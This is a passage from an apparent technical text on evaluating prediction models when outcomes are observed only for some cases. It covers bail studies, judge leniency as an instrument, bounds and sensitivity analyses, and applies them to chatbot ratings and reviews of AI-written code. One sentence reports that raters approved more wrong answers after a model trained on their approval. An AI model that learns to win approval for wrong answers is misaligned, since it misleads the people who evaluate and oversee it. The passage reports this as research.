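In the earlier example of 100 defendants with identical records, a model that gives everyone an 82.5% chance of appearing in court looks perfectly accurate when tested on the 40 people the judge released. A model that predicts 72%, the correct figure for all 100, scores worse because the test leaves out the 60 people in jail, only 65% of whom would have appeared.

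*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, notes that field studies of risk scores rarely discuss such distortions.

### How contraction works

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate a model despite selective labels. Their method, contraction, starts with the people a lenient judge released and lets the model detain some of them:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
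2. Choose a target release rate below that judge's.
3. Have the model rank the people the judge released from riskiest to safest.
4. Remove the riskiest until the number left equals the target rate times the judge's total caseload.
5. Count the failures to appear among those left and divide by the total caseload.
6. Compare the result with the same figure for a judge who really releases people at the target rate.

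Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to appear. Of those 90, the model would detain the 20 it ranks riskiest, 9 of whom had failed to appear. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 70 of 100.

| Per 100 cases | Released | Failed to appear | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Lenient judge, then model | 70 | 9 | 61 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 | 58 |

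The model would release as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer failures. Detaining 20 of the 90 at random would have prevented four failures on average, while the model would have prevented nine, which is well above chance. The model and the judge have to be compared at the same release rate because any judge can reduce failures by detaining more people.

Contraction uses only observed outcomes, since the lenient judge released all 70 people. But those 70 reflect both the judge's decisions and the model's. The judge had already detained ten people, perhaps for reasons missing from the model's data, and those detentions improve the model's measured performance.

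A court that replaced its judges with the model would need to know how the model performs alone. Suppose the model would release six of the ten people the lenient judge detained and 64 of the 90 the judge released, and that eight of those 64 failed to appear. Because the outcomes for the six are unknown, the model alone would produce between 8 and 14 failures, a range that includes the strict judge's 12. D'Amour explains that the width of the range depends on how many cases the model would accept that people rejected.

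### Testing the assumptions

Contraction assumes that the judges have similar caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly hears shoplifting cases and the strict judge hears robberies, the model will look good because it selects from the lenient judge's safer defendants. A researcher can compare ages, charges and criminal records across judges, but the caseloads may still differ in ways that nobody recorded. The best evidence that they are similar is a rule that assigns cases at random, or by a rota that has nothing to do with the defendant.

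Assignment is often random only within a group. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a manual for this kind of research, gives the example of the US Patent Office, which sends each application to a unit of specialists and then more or less randomly to an examiner in that unit. Researchers should therefore compare examiners in the same unit and year. For bail, they would compare judges who share a courthouse and a set of shifts.

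The method also needs a judge who releases at least as large a share of defendants as the model would, which is easy to check. If the most lenient judge releases 75% of defendants, contraction can't evaluate a model at a release rate of 80%. It also can't show how the people whom every judge detains would have behaved if released.

That judge also needs many cases. With 100 cases each, a difference between 9 and 12 failures could easily be chance. A researcher would need about 1,600 cases per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 9% and 12%. When caseloads are small, choosing the judge with the highest release rate also adds a bias, because that judge may have happened to get low-risk defendants. Pooling several lenient judges reduces both problems.

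Finally, the comparison assumes that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. This is doubtful when they also set conditions for release. If the lenient judge sends people to drug treatment and the strict judge doesn't, the people in the model's group may appear in court more often because of the treatment.

### The New York bail study

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They used records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model combined many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and the judges differed in leniency.

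Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulations, the model could either reduce crime (mainly failures to appear) by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could achieve either result while also reducing racial disparities.

Contraction alone is not enough to calculate either figure. Cutting the jail population by 41.9% means releasing many people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They based these estimates on differences in leniency between judges where they could. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried several assumptions about how much the judges had learned from unrecorded facts.

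The study also found signs that the judges made mistakes. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained extra defendants from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous. Judges were also too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. A model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, which suggests that much of the unpredictable variation in their decisions was noise.

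But a judge may have aims that the model ignores. Suppose a judge releases a single parent despite a high risk of a missed court date, because jail would leave the children without care. If the model detains the parent, the court has fewer missed dates, but the decision isn't necessarily better. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law limits judges to considering risk when they decide whether to release someone before trial. Their results held up when they allowed for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' jobs and marriages, but judges may have had other aims that weren't tested.

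Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data while assuming less about what judges want. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such errors was a clear improvement. Whether replacing all their decisions would also help depended on how one weighs the different harms.

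### When judges override an algorithm

Many courts now give judges a risk score that they are free to ignore. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges improve on the score when they ignore it. In a large mid-Atlantic city, they compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate.

If an algorithm releases everyone below some risk score, its failure rate depends on that whole group, including defendants whom judges detained. The researchers estimated this rate by extrapolating from judges of differing leniency. Suppose that, among defendants below the cutoff, 13% of those released fail under a judge who releases 70%, 14% under a judge who releases 80%, and 15% under a judge who releases 90%. Extending the line gives an estimate of 16% if everyone is released.

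The last step assumes that the trend continues. The judge who releases 90% has 13.5 failures per 100 defendants, so an overall rate of 16% implies that a quarter of the remaining ten would fail. If those ten are the defendants every judge is afraid to release, perhaps eight would fail, and the true rate would be 21.5%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with straight lines, with flexible curves, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants.

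On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the study covered only 62 judges, so that group is about six people.

The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. Unobservables can therefore improve one judge's decisions but only add noise to another's. As a result, a model evaluated by contraction will look better if the lenient judge it starts from is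 one of the better ones.

Researchers can also use this kind of variation to train a model. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the near-random assignment of New York judges to correct for outcomes the court never saw. The corrected algorithms no longer treated people with the same potential for misconduct differently by group, and they predicted misconduct more accurately.

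### A randomised trial of a risk score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave the judge a risk score at about half of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, chosen at random. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and eight other factors to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature.

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings with the score and 69.9% without it. The score did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

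Random assignment makes it possible to measure the difference in errors between two sets of decisions, even though neither total is known. The totals are unknown because one kind of error is detaining someone who would have behaved well if released. In the example used for contraction, let G be the number of defendants in every 100 who would appear if released. The strict judge releases 12 people who fail to appear and detains G − 58 who would have appeared, which makes G − 46 errors. The lenient judge and the model together make 9 + (G − 61) = G − 52 errors, which is six fewer whatever G is.

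By this count the lenient judge alone does best, with 18 + (G − 72) = G − 54 errors, because 11 of the 20 people the model detained would have appeared. Someone who considers a missed court date worse than an unnecessary detention might still prefer the model. We can use the data to measure the difference in each kind of error, but not to decide how much each kind should count.

The trial doesn't contradict the New York study. The Dane County score is a simple points system, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more flexible model on local data. They also simulated letting the model make the decisions, whereas the trial mainly measured the effect of giving a judge advice. Good predictions have little effect on a judge's decisions if the judge already knows most of what they convey or ignores the rest.

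### Judges as an instrumental variable

An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a case gets a label but has no other connection to the ground truth. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of decision maker, Z, as an instrument. It has to meet three conditions:

- Relevance: decision makers differ in how often they let the outcome be seen, even for cases with the same X.
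- Independence: among cases with the same X, who decides is unrelated to Y and to the unobservables.
- Exclusion: once we know S and Y, knowing who decided says nothing more about the recorded label.

These conditions alone aren't enough to determine how all defendants would behave. In the example, the lenient judge releases 20 more people per 100 than the strict judge, and 14 more appear. If we also assume monotonicity, which means that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 14/20 = 70% of the people on whom they disagree would appear. Economists call the people whose treatment depends on the judge compliers.

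Monotonicity fails if one judge is tougher on drug cases and another on violence. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed a test for such violations in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would and some others, neither the number of released people who fail to appear nor the number who appear can be lower under the lenient judge. The example passes because failures to appear rise from 12 to 18 and appearances from 58 to 72. If the strict judge's releases had led to 20 failures to appear, at least one assumption would have to be false.

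Coulibaly and colleagues prove that their test uses everything in the data that could reveal a violation of the assumptions. In court records that another researcher had used for a study of this kind, the test rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. A rejection doesn't show whether monotonicity or exclusion failed, and data that pass the test may still violate both.

More recent evidence also suggests that judges differ in more than leniency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate gave similar cases the same ruling 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Small decision trees could reproduce most magistrates' rulings, but the important variables differed between magistrates. Two magistrates disagreed in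 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. That alone would be compatible with monotonicity if the same magistrate were always stricter, but magistrates who follow different rules are unlikely to rank defendants in the same order.

The study also gives real examples of unobservables. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings contradicted every good simple model. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and traced each one to data errors, charges in other counties, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked.

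To estimate P(Y = 1 | X) for everyone, Chen and colleagues use the formula

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(SY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(S, Z \mid X)}$$

With two judges, this is the same 14/20 calculation. They prove that it gives the right answer for everyone exactly when, among people who differ only in unobservables, the judge's influence on a person's release is uncorrelated with that person's chance of having Y = 1. This would hold if a lenient judge increased everyone's chance of release by the same amount, so that the 20 extra people released were typical of all 100.

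In the example, the formula gives 70%, but 72 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants appeared. The true figure must therefore lie between 72%, if none of the ten people in jail would have appeared, and 82%, if all of them would have. The formula's answer is too low because the extra people a lenient judge releases are riskier than average.

The table lists what the two judges' records can establish, assuming large random caseloads and exclusion:

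| Quantity | Value in the example | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if the model detains more of the people the lenient judge released | 9 per 100 cases | None |
| Difference in errors between that combination and the strict judge | 6 per 100 cases | None |
| Share who would appear, among people only the lenient judge would release | 70% | Monotonicity |
| Share who would appear, among all defendants | 72% to 82% | None for the range, a strong one for a single figure |
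| Share who would appear, among people the lenient judge detained | 0% to 100% | No assumption made here narrows it |

Chen and colleagues compared classifiers trained with the formula and classifiers trained to do well in the worst case within such a range. They used 10,459 real loans, with ten simulated loan officers deciding which outcomes to hide. The worst-case classifiers did better even when the formula's assumption was true, perhaps because dividing one noisy estimate by another gives an unstable result. Ordinary propensity weighting did about as well as no correction, which is expected when officers act on information missing from the data.

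Another problem arises when there are many decision makers with few cases each. If a judge has decided only ten cases, the decision to release or detain one defendant changes the judge's estimated release rate by ten percentage points. The estimate then reflects facts about that defendant, which the instrument was supposed to exclude. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's leniency in each case from the judge's other cases only, relative to other judges who could have received the same case. When they applied this method to a study of how patents affect start-ups, the size and precision of the results changed noticeably.

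### Randomly asking for ratings

AI developers sometimes face almost the same problem as judges setting bail. Suppose AI agents write changes to a company's software and human reviewers approve or reject them. The company learns whether a change causes an outage only if a reviewer approves it. If the company assigns changes to reviewers at random, it can use contraction to evaluate a reward model. It takes the changes that the most lenient reviewer approved, lets the model reject more of them, and compares the outages from the remaining changes with those from changes a stricter reviewer approved. Reviewers who fix bugs before approving a change would violate exclusion, so the company should score a change only if the reviewer didn't edit it.

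A company collecting chatbot ratings can create an instrument by randomly varying how often or how prominently it asks for them, even though no judge decides who gets a label. A request shown after the answer can change S without changing whether the answer was correct. The company must not use the user's behaviour to decide when to ask. If it asks people who seem annoyed, the request is related to Y and independence fails.

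The larger feedback button described earlier is an instrument of this kind. These are the results for 5,000 factual answers with each button:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small button | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Large button | 240 | 90 | 73% |
| Extra ratings from the large button | 200 | 50 | 80% |

The extra ratings give the true figure of 80%, although the ratings from each button are misleading by themselves. The large button raised satisfied and dissatisfied users' chance of rating by the same five points, so the extra raters are typical of all users. If it had raised the chance by five points among satisfied users and 15 among dissatisfied ones, 57% of the extra ratings would have been positive. The company can't tell from the ratings which situation it is in.

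Without that assumption, the experiment describes only people who rate because of the larger button. Users who always rate contribute equally to both groups' ratings and cancel out, while those who never rate contribute to neither. Users who never rate account for most of the traffic here, since even the large button leaves 93% of answers unrated. A lenient bail judge leaves only 10% of outcomes hidden, so the same reasoning gives much tighter limits in court. The larger button may also irritate some regular raters enough that they stop rating, which would violate monotonicity.

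The extra ratings can still be useful for testing a reward model. Suppose the model correctly predicts 64 of the 80 ratings from the small button and 214 of the 330 from the large one. It predicts 80% of the small-button ratings correctly, but only (214 − 64)/(330 − 80) = 60% of the extra ones. The company would have missed this weakness if it had tested the model only on the small-button ratings.

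The company would learn more from several levels of request than from two. It could plot the share of positive ratings against the response rate and extend the line, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. Unlike a court, the company can choose the levels and bring the response rate at the highest one close to 100% for a small group.

Stronger requests can violate exclusion. A box that blocks the screen may get a response from almost everyone, but some people will click whatever closes it fastest, so the request affects the label as well as S. If Y is the user's satisfaction rather than factual accuracy, an annoying request could also change Y for later answers in the same conversation. The company can reduce this risk by analysing only the first answer after which a request might appear.

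### Why strict annotators are different

Strict and lenient annotators can't play the same role as strict and lenient judges, because a strict judge hides outcomes, while a strict annotator gives harsher labels. Suppose two annotators each rate every response in a random batch of 100, and one approves 60 while the other approves 80. Because every response is labelled, S doesn't vary, so relevance fails and the formula would divide the difference of 20 approvals by zero.

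The formula can mislead if annotators also skip items. Suppose 70 of the 100 responses in each batch are good. One annotator labels 80 and approves 60, and a stricter one labels 90 and approves 58. The formula estimates that (58 − 60)/(90 − 80) = −20% of responses are good. The error is obvious here because a percentage of responses can't be negative. If the stricter annotator had approved 65, the formula would have given 50%, which is plausible but 20 points too low.

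Differences in how often annotators skip could serve as an instrument only if the annotators would give the same label to any response they both rated. A company can check this by having them rate some of the same responses. If their labels differ, random assignment still helps measure how strict each annotator is, which is useful for correcting label noise but provides no information about the responses they skipped.

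## Filling in or bounding the labels of cases nobody checks

Neither comparing judges nor weighting the labels helps with a kind of case that never gets a label. A developer who wants a figure for such cases can either assume what the missing labels would be or report the range of figures that the possible labels allow.

### Treating agreement among experts as a label

If every worker at the Allegheny County hotline would dismiss a certain kind of call, the county never sees an outcome for it. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the agreement itself as the label. They assume that when knowledgeable people consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, the decision is right. The method has four steps:

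1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions. Every call has a decision, so nothing is missing at this stage.
2. Find the calls to which this model gives less than a 5% chance of investigation.
3. Add those calls to the training data with the label "no harm".
4. Train the risk model on the added calls and the investigated ones together.

The method assumes that calls workers confidently dismiss are harmless, and the researchers built the partly artificial hotline data to make this true. The method corrected the model's scores for those calls in that data, but it made little difference on the real data because workers confidently dismissed few calls.

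A confident prediction may also reflect the habits of one worker who takes most of the calls on a night shift. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat workers as agreeing on a case only if many workers influence the prediction in the same direction, or if no single worker has a noticeable influence. Because removal from home is a narrow measure of risk, they also label a call "at risk" if nearly all workers would investigate it, even if the child stayed at home.

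They tested this on emergency-department records with 20 simulated triage experts. The ground truth was whether a patient needed priority, but the recorded outcome was whether the patient was admitted to hospital. A model trained on that outcome had an AUROC of 0.796, and adding the experts' agreement raised it to between 0.858 and 0.860. A model that imitated the experts in every case reached at most 0.547, because the experts were bad at judging younger patients without pain. Every patient in these simulations had a recorded outcome, so the improvement came from correcting a narrow outcome rather than replacing missing ones.

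The researchers then made the simulated experts biased against women:

| Simulated bias | Recorded outcomes only | With experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method tolerates a bias that leaves some disagreement, but it copies one that everybody shares completely.

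On 46,544 real hotline calls, the researchers kept two outcomes out of training: whether the investigator confirmed the allegation, and whether the county offered the family services. Both outcomes were more common among the investigated calls that the new model scored highest than among those scored highest by a model trained only on removals, and the new model predicted removals about as well. These outcomes exist only for investigated calls, so the researchers couldn't use them to check the labels that the method had added to dismissed calls.

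### When reviewers never flag a kind of response

Suppose a company's reviewers can flag any of a chatbot's answers for a specialist to check, and the only labels are the specialist's verdicts. The reviewers never flag unit conversions or summaries of long reports. They know from experience that the conversions are nearly always right, while three in ten summaries contain a false claim, but nobody would notice it without reading the report.

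The two kinds of answer look the same in the log because no answer has a flag and all the reviewers agree. Expert consistency would label every answer "good". That label is almost always correct for the conversions, but for the summaries it would train a reward model to treat a false claim as harmless.

Checking each reviewer's influence would not reveal the problem, because all the reviewers have the same instructions and the same few minutes per answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating a large change in how often the model selects people from different groups, once the experts' labels are added, as another warning sign. In their simulations, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points when all experts rejected all women, and by 10 to 21 points under the milder biases. A company could make the same comparison for summaries. But a large change could also mean the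 old model had underrated summaries and the reviewers were right, so the company would still have to find out what the reviewers knew.

Agreement is also less trustworthy when a model trains on it. A chatbot that trains on reviewers' approval will produce more of whatever they let through, whereas call workers' habits don't determine which children are in danger. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters approved a larger share of wrong answers after the model had trained on approval.

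Using reviewers' agreement in place of missing outcomes is safer for cases they object to. If every reviewer rejects code changes that disable a security check, nobody sees what those changes would have done, but the reviewers have at least noticed a specific defect, whereas a reviewer who lets an answer through may have noticed nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues allow analysts to accept agreement in one direction only, so a company could use unanimous rejections as labels and leave cases no reviewer objects to unlabelled.

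### Letting the model fill in its own labels

Chang and Wiens fill in missing labels with the model's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting the model to the guesses. For medical tests, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the tested patients to predict illness.
2. Train another model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test, using the same features and the patient's group, such as sex.
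3. Give each untested patient the first model's prediction as a provisional label, so that 0.3 means a 30% chance of illness. Tested patients keep their results.
4. Retrain the first model on everyone, with a penalty that lowers its predictions for untested patients whom doctors would usually have tested.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

If Q is an untested patient's provisional label, p the new prediction and t the chance of a test, the patient adds this to the loss:

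$$-Q\log p - (1-Q)\log(1-p) - Q\log(1-pt)$$

The last term is the penalty. With a provisional label of 0.3, the loss is lowest at p = 0.29 if the patient had a 10% chance of being tested, and at p = 0.24 if that chance was 80%. Each positive test result counts twice in the full loss, so the final scores can rank patients but aren't probabilities.

The method assumes that test results are missing at random. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that, under that assumption, a model trained only on tested patients would approach the right answer given enough data. Pseudo-labels are meant to help when tests are scarce or concentrated among certain patients.

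In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and they tested one group twice as often as the other although its illness rate was half as high. The median AUROC was 0.787 with pseudo-labels, 0.815 with tested patients only and 0.657 when untested patients counted as healthy. Pseudo-labels were more reliable across different simulated relationships between features and illness, with a worst result of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training on tested patients only.

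For a more realistic experiment, the researchers used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had actually received a blood test for sepsis. They hid results according to simulated testing rules. The median AUROC was 0.620 with pseudo-labels, 0.593 with the best rival method and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. The performance gap between Black and white patients was smaller with pseudo-labels than with five of the eight rivals, but larger than with the other three.

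If a kind of patient never gets a test, t is zero and the penalty disappears. The best new prediction is then the provisional label, which was the first model's guess. Pseudo-labels can therefore help a model make better use of a few labels, but they provide no information about cases nobody checks. They also fail if labels are missing not at random. In the chatbot example, the first model would learn the misleading 88% and 50% from the ratings and use them to label the unrated responses. The chances of a rating are too small for the penalty to change the ranking.

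### Adding a fact from outside the data

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, let doctors act on facts that aren't in the records. Each patient has a risk score r, which combines the recorded features X with an unrecorded quantity Z, such as how ill the patient looks. If σ is the logistic curve, the model is

$$r = \beta \cdot X + Z, \qquad P(Y=1) = \sigma(r), \qquad P(S=1) = \sigma(\alpha r + \gamma \cdot X)$$

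Here α measures how strongly the chance of a test depends on risk, and γ represents other reasons for testing, such as an official screening age. Without further information, the number of untested patients who are ill could vary widely, so the researchers add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population with the disease, which public-health statistics often provide. The expertise constraint requires some features to affect testing only through risk. For example, a woman's height may slightly affect her risk of breast cancer, but a doctor has no other reason to consider it when ordering a scan.

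They applied the model to 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall prevalence at 2%. The tested women account for about 0.51 × 3% = 1.5 percentage points of this, which leaves about 0.5 points for the untested 49%. The constraint therefore implies that roughly 1% of untested women had cancer, a third of the rate among tested women.

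Without the prevalence constraint, the model predicted that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence. Britain invites women for routine screening only from the age of 50, so younger women who get tested are at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the model learned a more plausible trend.

The researchers also checked untested women who came back for a later visit. By then, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a diagnosis, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is better evidence than results from tested women alone, although women who return for a visit may differ from those who don't. As another check, the researchers left family history of breast cancer out of X. Women with the highest estimates of Z were about twice as likely to have that history as women with the lowest.

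A chatbot company rarely has a comparable outside figure, and the share of good responses changes with each new version. Even an overall figure wouldn't tell the company the share for each type of response. If 70% of all responses were good, the shares could be 60% for chat and 80% for factual answers, or the reverse.

The choice between them depends on the rest of the model, whose form doesn't suit the chatbot. The model has a single α, so good responses must be rated either more often than bad ones everywhere or less often everywhere. In the example, users rate good chat responses more often than bad ones, but good factual answers less often than bad ones. The expertise constraint is also hard to satisfy, because users may react directly to almost any visible feature of a response, such as its length or tone.

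### Worst-case bounds

A company that doesn't want to assume anything about unlabelled cases can consider the two extremes, in which none of them or all of them are good. For any kind of case, this gives

$$P(Y=1,S=1 \mid X) \;\leq\; P(Y=1 \mid X) \;\leq\; P(Y=1,S=1 \mid X) + P(S=0 \mid X)$$

Economists associate these bounds with Charles Manski, who developed them from 1989 onwards. In the chatbot example, 300 of the 5,000 responses have a thumbs-up and 4,660 have no rating, so between 300 and 4,960 are good, or 6% to 99.2%. For factual answers, the range is 40 to 4,960, or 0.8% to 99.2%.

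The width of the range equals the share of cases without a label, so labeling a larger share of cases narrows it, while more traffic alone doesn't. The lenient bail judge released 90 of 100 defendants, so the range for the share of defendants who would appear was only ten points wide.

Variation in who gets a label can also narrow the range. With the larger feedback button, 240 factual answers had a thumbs-up and 90 a thumbs-down, so between 4.8% and 98.2% were good. If the company chose at random who saw which button, the true share must lie within both buttons' ranges, allowing for chance differences between the groups. Chen and colleagues note that bounds improve when decision makers follow different rules, whereas their formula for a single figure requires them to use unrecorded facts in similar ways.

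### Limiting how far unlabelled cases can differ

The unrated answers are unlikely to be all bad or all good. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst set a limit on how much labelled and unlabelled cases with the same X may differ.

Half of the rated factual answers are good. If the share among unrated answers is within ten points of that, it lies between 40% and 60%. Since 1.6% of the answers have a rating, the upper limit for all factual answers is

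$$0.016 \times 50\% + 0.984 \times 60\% = 59.8\%$$

and the lower limit is 40.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other limits:

| Largest difference allowed | Good chat responses | Good factual answers | Which type is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | Chat |
| 10 points | 79% to 98% | 40% to 60% | Chat |
| 20 points | 70% to 99% | 30% to 70% | Can't tell |
| 31 points | 59% to 99% | 19% to 81% | Can't tell |
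| No limit | 6% to 99% | 1% to 99% | Can't tell |

The true differences are just over 30 points, so a limit of ten points produces narrow ranges that exclude the truth and a ranking that looks certain but is wrong. The company doesn't know the true differences, but it can calculate that its conclusion about chat holds only if they are less than about 20 points. It then has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible, which it clearly is for ratings that people volunteer.

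Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold a breakdown level. They studied personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They calculated how much funded and unfunded applicants would have to differ for the gap in accuracy to disappear. They also found that different limits led to sizeable changes in which applicants counted as low risk.

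Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive the limit, rather than guess it, from a related outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether an applicant defaulted on other debts, or from the random assignment of decision makers. But all these limits are relative to labelled cases with the same X, so the paper assumes that every kind of case has some chance of a label. If reviewers have never checked a kind of response, there is no labelled share to start from, and the range runs from 0% to 100% unless the analyst assumes that the responses resemble some other kind.

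### Sensitivity analysis of 165,000 bail decisions

In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) asked how much hidden information could change the predicted results of a bail algorithm. They used 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city. Judges had released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants later missed a court date.

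The researchers used one hidden number per defendant to represent everything a judge might have noticed that the database lacked. This number could affect the judge's decision and the defendant's chance of missing court, both with and without bail. They assumed that it pushed all three in the same direction, so judges were more likely to set bail for defendants who were riskier in ways the database didn't record. They estimated a range of effect strengths compatible with the data and with loose starting assumptions, rather than choosing the strengths themselves, and calculated the results of each possible release policy across that range.

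The ranges were narrowest for policies that released about as many people as the judges had, and widened as policies moved away from current practice. Ignoring hidden information made the predicted number of missed court dates too low for a policy of releasing almost everyone. Even so, some policies released more people than the judges did and had fewer missed dates.

Jung and colleagues then built three artificial datasets with known outcomes and hid some of the defendants' features. Their ranges contained the true results in all three. An older method, in which the analyst sets the strength of the hidden factor by hand, often missed the true results. The researchers stress that no method can measure hidden information from the data. Their method replaces a limit chosen by hand with assumptions about the form of the model, and users may find those assumptions harder to judge.

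They also studied whether hidden information would change the ranking of defendants. In an invented example, a court records defendants' ages but not their sex, and judges set bail only for young men:

| Defendants | Share of all defendants | Released without bail? | Would miss court if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 40% | No | 20% |
| Young women | 10% | Yes | 5% |
| Older men | 40% | Yes | 10% |
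| Older women | 10% | Yes | 10% |

Among those released, 5% of young defendants and 10% of older ones miss court, so older defendants look riskier. If the judges released everyone, 17% of young defendants and 10% of older ones would miss court.

Jung and colleagues argue that such reversals are rare in practice. They prove that the ranking of groups stays the same if judges know each defendant's true risk and release everyone below the same cut-off, and if risk follows a bell curve with the same spread in every group. In the artificial datasets, rankings based only on released defendants led to policies almost as good as those based on complete information.

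This argument doesn't apply to voluntary ratings. A single cut-off hides the riskiest members of every group, so every group looks better than it is. In the chatbot example, users are less likely to rate bad chat responses than good ones, but less likely to rate good factual answers than bad ones. The ratings therefore make the chat responses look better than they are and the factual answers look worse.

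### Ranking two models without scoring either

Worst-case bounds can be too wide to give a useful estimate of a model's quality, as with a range of 6% to 99.2%, but a developer often needs only to know which of two models is better. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) recommends bounding the difference between two policies directly, because some of the uncertainty affects both equally and cancels out.

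Suppose AI agents have written 1,000 code changes, and reviewers have checked 600 of them. Two models predict which changes work. Their predictions match on 380 of the 400 unchecked changes and differ on the other 20.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on checked changes | 540 | 480 | 60 |
| Correct on unchecked changes | 0 to 400 | 0 to 400 | −20 to 20 |
| Accuracy on all changes | 54% to 94% | 48% to 88% | 4 to 8 points |

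The two ranges for accuracy overlap almost completely, yet A is better whatever the missing labels are. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 20 disagreements can affect the difference in accuracy. This result holds whatever reviewers' reasons were for leaving those changes unchecked, even if they were certain to skip them.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this idea from two given models to all possible ones. They ask whether any algorithm could make fewer errors than the current one for each of two groups of people, without widening the gap between their selection rates. Similar questions arise under American employment law, where a hiring test can be illegal if an equally useful alternative would discriminate less.

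The paper proves that the analyst needs to try only one set of missing labels, not every possible set. The analyst fills in each missing label with the current algorithm's verdict, which is the most favourable assumption for that algorithm. If an alternative still makes fewer errors, it would do so whatever the true labels were. In the example with code changes, if B is the current model, filling in the labels this way gives B 880 correct verdicts and A 920. A's lead of 40 verdicts is the low end of the four-to-eight-point range.

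If no set of labels would put the current algorithm among the best, the method constructs an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and gives a guaranteed minimum for the improvement. The result is theoretical so far, and the researchers are still working on software and applications to real data. The proof doesn't cover kinds of case that never get a label, although the simpler comparison between two fixed models works for them.

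Whether a comparison can show which of two models is better depends on how many cases have labels and how often the models disagree on the rest. Model A is certain to be better than model B only if its lead in correct predictions on the checked cases is larger than the number of unchecked cases on which they disagree. Users rated only 420 of the chatbot's 10,000 responses, so a model could lead by at most 420. If two reward models disagreed on 5% of the 9,580 unrated responses, or 479, no result on the rated responses could show which was better.

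## Labelling cases chosen at random

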